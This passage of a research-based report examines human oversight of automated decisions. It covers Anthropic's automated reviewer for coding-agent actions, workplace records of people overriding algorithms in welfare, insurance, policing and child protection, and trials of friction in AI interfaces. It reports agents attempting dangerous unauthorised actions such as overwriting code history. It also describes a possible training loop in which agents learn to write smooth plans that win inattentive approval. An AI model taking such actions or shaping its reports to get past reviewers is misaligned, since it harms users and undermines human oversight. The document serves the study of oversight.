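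In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous without authorisation. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite its history.

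If these rates held for the 1,000 prompts in the example, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous requests and about four harmless ones. It would approve nearly 99 percent of all requests, a higher share than human users approve.

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored how much harm an action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that scored at least 7 out of 10, such as deleting rows from a live company database, counted as serious. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

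These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flagged. Suppose that people ran equal numbers of sessions in each mode and that 12 sessions in each involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the two modes were equally safe. Uneven flagging could also hide part of a real advantage. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode.

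Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so if people were following similar advice at the time, the agent would have had more chances to damage something important in manual sessions. Some of the harmful actions in those sessions may never have produced a prompt, because a user's standing rule had already allowed them. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules. That would be an advantage of auto mode, but little evidence of how well people read the prompts they do see. The grader was an AI model and may also have been poor at judging what a user has authorised, which is the reviewer's main weakness.

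The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the size of the difference, but it points in the same direction as the experiment with the testers, which had different flaws. In tests, outside firms working with Anthropic also found that auto mode stopped most or all of the harmful actions they tried. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation.

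This evidence supports using auto mode over clicking through prompts or turning them off, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than careful review. Anthropic wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether agents wear down oversight

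Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute inattentive approval to how companies design agents. The person who approves an agent's actions usually also wants the task finished, and has to follow a fast stream of commands, explanations and partial results. The more reliable the agent becomes, the less practice that person gets at spotting and fixing problems. Mitchell and colleagues take this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators lose the skills they need for the rare emergencies in which the machine fails.

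They also describe how training could make the problem worse. A tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers then train the agent to win approval, it may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Readability seems to help people judge plans, but it could then lead them to approve bad ones.

Their remedies include asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. They also want organisations to ensure that whoever approves an action doesn't benefit from its approval. They recommend automated checks only as a supplement to human review, and only for properties that don't require judgement. Deciding whether a vague request covers a risky action requires judgement, and Anthropic's reviewer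 gets this decision wrong more often than any other.

The evidence is stronger for declining attention than for declining skill. The usage records and surveys fit the claim that people stop reading prompts, but much of the evidence for lasting skill loss comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and tasks such as essay writing. The lower refusal rate among testers who had already answered many prompts looks more like habituation or fatigue than lost expertise. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop only as a possibility.

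Defenders of automated checks can reply that nobody could review everything even with perfect attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half their working week. Anthropic believes that requiring people to approve each action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for the decisions that need it, so the two sides disagree less about routine prompts than about whether people will still be able to handle those decisions.

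After an automated check removes the routine requests, a larger share of the remaining prompts should involve a real problem. In the cost model, this raises *p*, the chance of an error, and makes each prompt more worth reading. But someone who has not followed the agent's work for an hour may be less able to recognise the problem, which would lower *d*, the chance that the person's check catches it. Neither Anthropic's nor Amazon's account reports how people answer the remaining prompts.

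## Workplace records: what overriding an algorithm costs and whether it helps

A developer who refuses a coding agent's command rarely has to explain why. Clerks, police officers and insurance doctors may have to, and their employers can make overriding an algorithm harder with forms, approvals and monthly counts of cases. The longest records come from systems much simpler than today's AI models. Most add up weighted answers to a questionnaire or compare a claim with a list, but people still have to decide whether to accept or override the result. Some of these systems have handled hundreds of thousands of cases.

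### Jobseekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer and chose from fixed answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The software turned the answers into a score and assigned the person a profile. Two percent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

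Clerks could change the profile but did so in well under 1 percent of cases. HIIG reports that the rules made a change difficult. Jobseekers had even less power over the result. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which gathered statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and jobseekers, called for such a right.

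This low rate shows that clerks hardly ever used the formal way of disagreeing. It doesn't prove that they agreed with nearly every result or never interfered, because they also entered the answers. A clerk who foresaw a bad result could have chosen a different answer from the 22, which might have changed the profile without recording an override.

### Insurance denials at Cigna

The American insurer Cigna used to pay many small claims without looking at them closely. Rejecting a claim on medical grounds normally involved a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars, which was often more than the claim was worth. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX that removed most of this cost:

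1. Software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for it.
2. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial.
3. A Cigna doctor signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.
4. The patient receives a letter with the doctor's signature and can appeal.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. Spending one minute on each of those would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. No doctor could have checked that many cases in two months, however well the software presented them. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled, although ProPublica did not report a quota or a penalty for slow work.

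Patients had to do most of the work of disagreeing. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. A patient may pay a bill they know is wrong because an appeal would take more effort than the money is worth. In the cost model, this is the case in which *r* is greater than *L* + *a*.

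The savings depended on how little it cost to accept the software's denials. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. An ordinary medical review could cost more than that, so many of these denials would not be worth making if a doctor had to examine each file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said that it identified claims the company had a right to reject. The documents don't show how many denials were wrong. Appeal results wouldn't show the overall error rate either, because the few patients who appeal are probably not typical. Two Cigna members later sued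 in federal court in California, The Hospitalist reported, alleging that the company had failed to review claims as thoroughly as state rules require.

### Police and prison scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers enter her case in the VioGén system. The *VioGén Adversarial Audit* (2024) by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms from outside, describes the version in use until 2025. Officers marked each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the software assigned one of five risk levels, which activated a set of protection measures. Officers could raise the risk level but not lower it.

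Spanish police kept the risk level that VioGén assigned automatically in 95 percent of cases. This often-quoted figure goes back at least to a 2014 study, according to Eticas and to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Spanish officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, but it isn't clear whether they had counted again.

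Raising a risk level seems to take little work at the keyboard, but it can create work for the police force, which has to provide patrols and monitor the aggressor. Workload may therefore discourage overrides both by leaving officers little time to question a score and by making a higher score harder to act on. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic result when Covid-19 added to their work, but gives no figures. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, adds that the score anchors how officers interpret everything else. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with VioGén. The criminologist Juan Jose Medina told the BBC, in *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, that there are no good answers on how officers use the tool.

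Some low scores preceded killings. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, reported that at least 247 women had been killed by current or former partners after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review examined 98 of these cases and found that 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives the figure as 55 of 247, which mixes up the two totals.)

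About 85 percent of active cases were at the lower levels in late 2024, so more than half of the killings would be expected there even if the score were fairly good. Those deaths alone therefore don't show that officers should have overridden the scores. On these figures, a case at a higher level was roughly four times as likely to end in a killing, although this compares many years of deaths with one month's cases. Killings are also so rare that an officer has little chance of picking out the women in most danger from the tens of thousands with low scores. Further violence is much more common. About 14 percent of women at low risk reported being harmed again, so officers may have more chances to make useful overrides than the homicide figures suggest.

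Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi in decisions about temporary leave and parole. Staff interview each prisoner every six months and rate up to 43 factors, and the software estimates the risk of reoffending and other harm. About 100 staff validators then decide whether the result fits the information their colleagues entered. An official told AlgorithmWatch that validators reach the same result as the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

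Agreement with RisCanvi may also come from the way people enter information. Trained staff first make judgements about the prisoner, and the software only combines them into the risk level that the validator sees. A validator who trusts those judgements has few reasons to disagree with the result. High agreement with RisCanvi is therefore different from high agreement with an AI model that assesses the prisoner directly from the file.

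A new version of VioGén took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), by which time police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the system can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that officers have to enter more information. These changes may improve the scores and what officers know about a case, but entering more data takes time, and neither change makes it easier to raise a score. Sanz Gallardo expects the reform to give human judgement a larger role, but the article's only override figure predates the reform.

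Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the RisCanvi algorithm, proposed improvements to its accuracy and transparency, and the Catalan government planned an update for 2025. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, so staff had no current score to accept or override.

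### Child-protection calls in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a statistical model since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A call screener collects the details of a report and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a court will remove a child from the home within two years. The screener recommends whether to investigate the report ("screen it in"), and a supervisor makes the final decision.

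In the tool's early years, a score of 18 or more for removal from the home led to a "mandatory screen-in", an investigation that only a supervisor could override. The supervisor had to type a reason, a step the designers added to make people reflect. By 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software replaced the highest scores with a "high-risk" label and preselected an investigation if the household included a child under 16. For scores of 12 or less, it preselected the option not to investigate if every child was at least 7. Supervisors could override both defaults and regularly did. The county still describes the tool as a support for professional judgement.

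Staff mentioned other deterrents to overriding besides approval and typing. Some felt pressure to follow the score or didn't want to do the extra work of disagreeing. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff had overridden the mandatory flag. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but some believed there was an unspoken one. A supervisor described agreeing with a flag to avoid being accused of not using the tool.

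They still overrode it often. An early study that the county cites found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61 percent from December 2016 to November 2018, which implies that staff overrode 39 percent. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found an override rate of 34 percent between August 2016 and December 2017.

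| System | Results people changed | Known obstacles to changing them |
|---|---|---|
| Polish jobseeker profiles | Well under 1% | Restrictive rules |
| Cigna's PXDX denials | Not published | Number of cases, monthly scorecards, appeals by patients |
| VioGén | About 5%, upwards only | Workload, a ban on lowering the score |
| RisCanvi | 5% or less | None reported |
| Allegheny mandatory screen-ins | About 25–39% | Supervisor approval, a written reason, monitoring, fear of blame |

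The system with the longest list of obstacles to overriding also has the highest override rate. The systems differ in too many other ways to show that obstacles encourage overrides. For instance, the Allegheny figures cover only the most serious flags, whereas the Spanish ones cover every case. But an organisation can't infer from its override rate how hard it is to disagree with the algorithm.

### How the costs differ

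Employers can make it harder to disagree with an algorithm in several ways, which have different effects in the cost model. Time pressure raises the checking cost and can stop people from looking for errors at all. At Cigna, it had this effect without a required form or a supervisor's approval. Requiring a written reason or a supervisor's approval raises only the override cost, so it is easier to see than time pressure but will often discourage checking less.

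Monitoring override rates also makes the next override harder for people who think they have used up their allowance for the month, even if that override is the best justified of all. A target for completed cases has the same effect, because someone who is behind will find it harder to spare the time for any correction.

Fear of blame changes the loss from an error. The model assumes that a mistake is equally bad whether a person accepted the software's output or replaced it with their own, but at work the consequences can be very different. If a screener overrides a high-risk flag and the child is later hurt, the record will show that the software gave a warning. If the screener follows the flag and a family goes through a needless investigation, few people will probably ask why. The screener may then prefer to follow the flag even when an override is more likely to be right. The reports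 of pressure in Allegheny fit this account, but the override rates there suggest that the pressure was far from decisive.

### The case for keeping overrides costly

Obstacles to overriding an algorithm can improve decisions if people tend to override outputs they should have accepted. The best evidence that they do comes from American bail courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial and may override an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random.

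Evaluating such decisions is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. The researchers dealt with this by comparing judges who handled similar cases. They also found that the other 10 percent of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

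Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found a similar division in a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6 percent on average but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Past sales are a poor guide to demand for these products, and a merchant may know something that isn't yet in the data.

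Decisions made without software can also be poor. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk reports for investigation and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones, according to the county. This comparison favours the tool, because the tool's own score defines which reports were high-risk. But *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) provides other evidence that staff were inconsistent, finding that senior call screeners persistently sent reports for investigation at higher rates. If the decision depends on who takes the call, some overrides will reflect the screener's habits rather than the family's circumstances.

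In ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*, Castillo describes the RisCanvi software as about as accurate as human experts, more lenient than they are, and useful for consistency. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, found that people predicted reoffending better with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. If the software and the experts are equally accurate, a disagreement between them doesn't show which is right, but it may be a good reason to look at the case again. A ban or a heavy penalty on overriding would prevent that.

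Current AI models can leave people with even less to add. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, letting the human testers overturn the AI reviewer's decisions would have stopped a handful of commands it missed and released hundreds it blocked. But in Huang and colleagues' small medical example, the clinician working alone was right more often than the AI. Whether to make overrides difficult therefore depends on the task and the people, and a more capable model doesn't justify doing so in every setting.

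### Overriding scores that were wrong

A software fault in Allegheny let De-Arteaga and colleagues study which outputs people override. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool showed screeners scores that were too low or too high. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

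Screeners often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they sent for investigation later received county services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases with the same displayed scores. The investigators who visited the families never saw the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

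The results for mandatory screen-ins were weaker. Staff overrode 43 percent of the flags that appeared even though the correct score was below the threshold, compared with 34 percent of all flags. They were somewhat selective, but still sent 57 percent of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation. Some of these families may have needed an investigation anyway, for reasons the tool didn't consider.

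Requiring a supervisor's approval to dismiss flagged cases doesn't seem to have affected decisions much. The fault hid the flag on some cases that deserved one, so staff could dismiss those without approval. If the requirement had strongly discouraged dismissals, staff should have dismissed more of these cases than of those correctly flagged, but they investigated about the same share of both. However, the fault didn't affect cases at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Further analysis of the same decisions found a slight tendency to follow the tool too readily when dismissing a case required approval.

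De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff could correct the scores because they had other information. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records in a database that the fault had not affected. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score, and anyone who sees only the output, may be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

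This helps reconcile the Allegheny results with those from the bail courts. The screeners had the data that was missing from the score they were correcting, while most of the judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working as intended. People with more information don't always use it well, as the judges who overreacted to striking events show. But a person without extra information can improve on a sound algorithm only by weighing the same facts better.

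The two kinds of disagreement can be hard to tell apart. A screener may have new information, such as that a father with a criminal record, whose presence on the report raised the score, is in jail and has no contact with the child. Another worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant. The tool may already have taken the sentence into account, in which case the worker was disagreeing about how much it should count. The worker could well be right, but statistical models often make this kind of judgement better than people do.

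### Why a comparison group matters

A record of overrides shows what people decided, but it is hard to judge those decisions by their outcomes because a decision can change the outcome. If a supervisor dismisses a high-risk report and the child comes to no harm, the override looks correct. But if the supervisor orders an investigation and the child comes to no harm, the investigation may have been unnecessary or may have prevented the harm. The same difficulty arises with police protection in Spain. To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to compare them with similar cases in which the software's recommendation was followed.

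The choice of comparison can also reverse the apparent result. The county says that its tool reduced racial disparities. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom staff referred for investigation fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points, after allowing for changes in reports that the tool didn't affect. GroupLens says that the workers reduced the tool's disparities. Both can be true because the county compares staff with and without the tool, while GroupLens compares staff who have the tool with the tool acting alone. Together, the findings suggest that staff with the tool treated Black and white families more equally than either the staff or the tool would have alone, though more equal treatment doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions.

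A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in Larimer County, Colorado, also found smaller racial gaps when staff were given a similar tool. None of these workplace studies varied how hard it was to override the software while keeping the software itself the same. The hospital trial of a hard-to-override drug alert came close to doing this, and it found more compliance but also delayed treatment.

### Which overrides a cost discourages

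Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Staff override 80 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones. If every override of a wrong recommendation fixes an error and every override of a right one creates an error, there are 110 errors, ten more than if nobody had intervened. The table, also using illustrative numbers, shows how this would change if the organisation made overriding harder.

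| Effect of the added cost | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 100) | Right recommendations overridden (of 900) | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added cost | 80 | 90 | 110 |
| Halves all overrides | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Mainly stops mistaken overrides | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Mainly stops correct overrides | 40 | 80 | 140 |

Friction that discourages good and bad overrides equally can't produce better results than the software alone. In this example, making overrides harder and harder would bring the number of errors down to 100, at which point the staff would contribute nothing and the organisation could save their salaries. Human review is worth having only if people override wrong outputs often enough to outweigh their mistakes, and friction improves the results further only if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones.

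Time pressure and caps on the number of overrides are unlikely to deter bad overrides more than good ones, because they depend on how busy a person is or how many cases they have already changed. Requiring a written reason may do better. The screener who knows that the father is in jail can explain this in a sentence, whereas someone acting on a vague dislike of the score has to invent an explanation. But a judge who overreacts to a shocking detail can also easily put it in writing, and an experienced worker may find it hard to describe what sounded wrong in a caller's voice.

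Supervisor approval could separate good override requests from bad ones if the supervisor looks at the evidence and knows something about the case. If supervisors mainly worry about the monthly override figures, they will turn down good requests too, and staff will stop asking. Several Allegheny workers said they had stopped sending feedback about the tool because the replies only explained why the score was right. Staff who expect that answer have little reason to explain an error, even when only they can see it.

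## Trials that make accepting AI output slower or more deliberate

Requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval adds work for people who disagree with an algorithm. Some researchers have instead added work for people who accept an AI's output or ask to see it. They hope that people who can't accept with a single click will think about what they are accepting. Under the cost model, delay alone should do little to encourage this, but a step that gets people to do part of the check should do more.

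### Six ways to slow people down

The office worker who approves AI-drafted replies to customers could meet this extra work in six forms:

- *A forced wait.* The worker reads the customer's message, and the draft appears 20 seconds later.
- *Advice on request.* The worker starts on a reply and sees the AI's draft only after pressing a button.
- *Answering first.* The worker writes down an answer, sees the draft, and then keeps or changes the answer.
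- *An extra click.* The worker presses Accept and then has to confirm.
- *A required reason.* The worker reads the draft and types why it is right before sending it.
- *Challenging questions.* The AI asks about the customer's problem, and the worker writes the reply.

The wait and the extra click only add time, unless the worker uses that time to think. Advice on request makes the worker decide whether to use the AI at all. The other three require some of the thinking needed to check the AI's output, although a worker who must give a reason can just type "looks fine".

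Answering before seeing the AI's output gives the worker the most to check it against, but it takes a long time for drafts. In the office example, writing a reply takes 300 seconds, so a worker who had to write one before seeing each draft would save no time. When 1.5 percent of drafts are wrong, a check that catches four errors in five is worth about 18 seconds per draft. A one-line note of what the reply should say might take no longer than that. Answering first suits short judgements better, such as whether a scan looks normal.

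### Answering before the AI does

Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" for emergency doctors in 2003. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice and found that forcing steps reduced overreliance more than showing people an explanation of the AI's recommendation did. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, report that one of these steps was a wait before the AI's suggestion appeared.

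Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The gains were larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking. These designs may therefore be least effective for people who are not inclined to check AI output on their own.

Later trials of answering before seeing the AI's output have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to each classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. A random half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and gave a verdict, then saw the AI's and could listen again and change their answer.

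All participants had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but the researchers made it less accurate as the session went on. It was correct on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last, and answering first did not improve it overall. In the final block, people who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's verdict first. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, these are also the rates at which people overrode it. With 24 people in each group, a gap this size in a single block (about 1.7 standard errors) could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

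People in the answer-first group formed useful judgements of their own, and their accuracy before they saw the AI's verdict stayed about the same from the first block to the last. After seeing it, they changed some of their correct answers to incorrect ones. Their confidence in their own verdicts had fallen faster than their trust in the AI, which Schlicker and colleagues think may explain these changes.

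Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what they had been told. Suppose a doctor judges 80 percent of recordings correctly, the AI judges 96 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 86 percent of the time. Answering first shows the doctor that they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is wrong.

A run of disagreements is more informative. The same doctor would disagree with a 96-percent-accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, and with an AI that is always wrong on about eight in ten. But people seldom noticed the pattern. Only six of the 48 reported the decline without being asked. Software could count the disagreements and warn users when the number jumps.

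*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a second trial, in which having physicians answer before the AI brought no measurable benefit. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 American physicians work through written cases with an AI. Reasoning scores averaged 82 percent when the physician gave the first opinion and 85 percent when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

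The order affected the AI as well. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, an AI that was first given the physician's three diagnoses included all of them in its own answer 48 percent of the time. When the AI answered first, all three diagnoses matched only 3 percent of the time. An AI's agreement may therefore repeat the doctor's opinion rather than independently confirm it. Bihorac suggests that the doctor and the AI should each record an impression before either sees the other's.

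A recent medical review still recommends that doctors form an assessment before they consult an AI. There may be good reasons for this besides catching errors. Schlicker and colleagues accept that answering first slows diagnosis, but think it may help doctors keep their skills.

### Extra clicks and delays

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added a click earlier, before people could see the AI's answer. After a short quiz, 100 people recruited online in the United States answered 40 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see the AI's answer.

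For 53 of the participants, the researchers added a second button in any subject where the participant had beaten the AI on the quiz. A message beside it compared the participant's likely score with the AI's and asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction. The AI was an old model that the researchers had weakened in two subjects. It was right about 30 percent of the time in foreign policy and mathematics, 60 percent in computer science and 90 percent in biology.

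Participants in the friction group looked at the AI's answer less often in every subject, while their accuracy hardly differed from the other group's. They got 46 percent of foreign policy questions right, compared with 40 percent in the other group, and 66 percent of mathematics questions, compared with 67 percent. They spent an average of about 5 seconds longer per question in foreign policy and 4 seconds longer in mathematics, although these differences were generally not significant. Both groups had to spend at least 15 seconds on each question, which may have hidden some of the time the friction added.

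Participants also looked at the AI's answer less often in biology, where nobody had to press a second button. This side effect could lower accuracy, because the AI was right far more often in biology than the participants, who averaged 67 percent. In this trial, however, both groups were equally accurate in biology. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned of the AI's weakness in one subject may have assumed it was weak in the others.

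The trial also can't separate the effect of the click from that of the message, because no group saw an extra click without the message. Some participants who explained why they hadn't looked mentioned "Being told the AI would mostly get it wrong". In the cost model, that message raises people's estimate of *p*, the chance that the output is wrong, so it would probably have had some effect even without a second button.

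Joshi and Vogel asked 29 people to write prompts for AI-generated short stories, and made short prompts slower to submit. In one version, participants had to hold down the Submit button for up to 60 seconds. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Participants could reduce either requirement by writing a longer prompt, and avoid it entirely by writing 150 words.

Participants wrote longer prompts and felt that the stories were more their own, but they also reported more effort and frustration. With the Submit button, the median prompt was 35 words, which still required holding the button for 46 seconds. At least half the participants therefore waited that long instead of writing another 115 words. In a second experiment, with 30 people, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt. Prompts again became longer, but people felt no greater ownership of the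 stories.

### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Chatbot users are also tempted to accept finished text without thinking about it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) compared six designs meant to keep them involved. Twenty-four people each wrote eight texts of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one text with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot, and one without AI. Afterwards they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

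| What the user had to do | Increase in sense of ownership (5-point scale) | Better recall than with an ordinary chatbot? | Better at recognising their own sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions, with no text supplied | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Write at least 20 words to get about half as many back | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| Build a text from one-sentence replies | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| Unlock the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 | Yes | No |
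| Write a tentative answer before the reply | 1.04 | No | No |
| Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No |

"No" in the table means the study found no statistically significant improvement. All six designs raised the workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot, which people used for 3.15 minutes per text. The design with the 20-word minimum added the most time, at 3.41 minutes, and the one that asked questions added 2.96 minutes, the second most.

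On average, writing with each of the six designs also took longer than writing without AI. People who wrote alone felt more ownership of their text and remembered more of it than people who used any of the designs. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught more errors. Friction that makes using an AI slower than working unaided needs a benefit of that kind to justify it.

### Questions and planning steps

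Bihorac reports that questions worked better in a trial with medical students in China, where one AI gave answers on request and another gave no answers but asked students to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case. Of those who started with the questioning AI alone, 24.6 percent were right, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could get answers from the start and 9 percent of those who had no AI. The analysis left out 107 of the 496 students, and a single case is a narrow test. The trial measured learning, so it doesn't show whether the questions would stop a qualified doctor from accepting a wrong answer.

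Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested a planning step in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. The scaffolds were panels that appeared between the user's request and the AI's draft, and "metacognitive" means that they concerned thinking about how to do the work. The first panel asked about the message, the reader and the aim. The second offered choices about analysis, structure and points to consider. In the trial, 297 people wrote two professional briefs with an AI, such as a proposal for a four-day working week. A random half had the panels for the first brief, and nobody had them for the second.

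People with the panels wrote better briefs, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 when an AI graded the texts and by 0.44 points when human raters graded a sample of them. But they took an average of 27.8 minutes to write the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for people without the panels. They also reported a higher mental workload, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful.

On the second brief, which had no panels, both groups took just under 11 minutes, but those who had used the panels earlier still wrote slightly better briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions. Three days later, they were also more likely to remember what both briefs were about, although only about half the participants answered the follow-up survey.

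People did all the extra work before the AI wrote a draft, so the briefs may have improved because the AI received better instructions, not because people read its drafts more carefully. In that case, the drafts would contain fewer errors, but people would be no better at catching them. People who have stated their aims should also find it easier to notice when a draft misses those aims, but the experiment didn't test this.

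### Does checking work better than delay?

The results support only part of the distinction between checking and delay. Steps that merely obstruct people seem to work mainly by discouraging them from using the AI. In the trial by Collins and colleagues, people looked at the AI's answers less often and were no more accurate. In the chatbot study, hiding the reply did improve recall, but one participant said "I just wrote it myself", and another was busy coping with the sudden loss of information instead of developing ideas. Obstruction is useful if the aim is to reduce the use of AI, but these results are little help in judging how carefully people check the outputs they do use.

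The wait that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested seems to be an exception, since people overrelied less on the AI when they had to wait. This is consistent with the cost model if people work on the problem while they wait for the suggestion.

Designs that left people part of the task did better than designs that only added obstacles. Only the chatbot that asked questions and the one that gave a single sentence at a time improved both kinds of memory, and both required the user to put the text together. The planning panels improved the work people produced.

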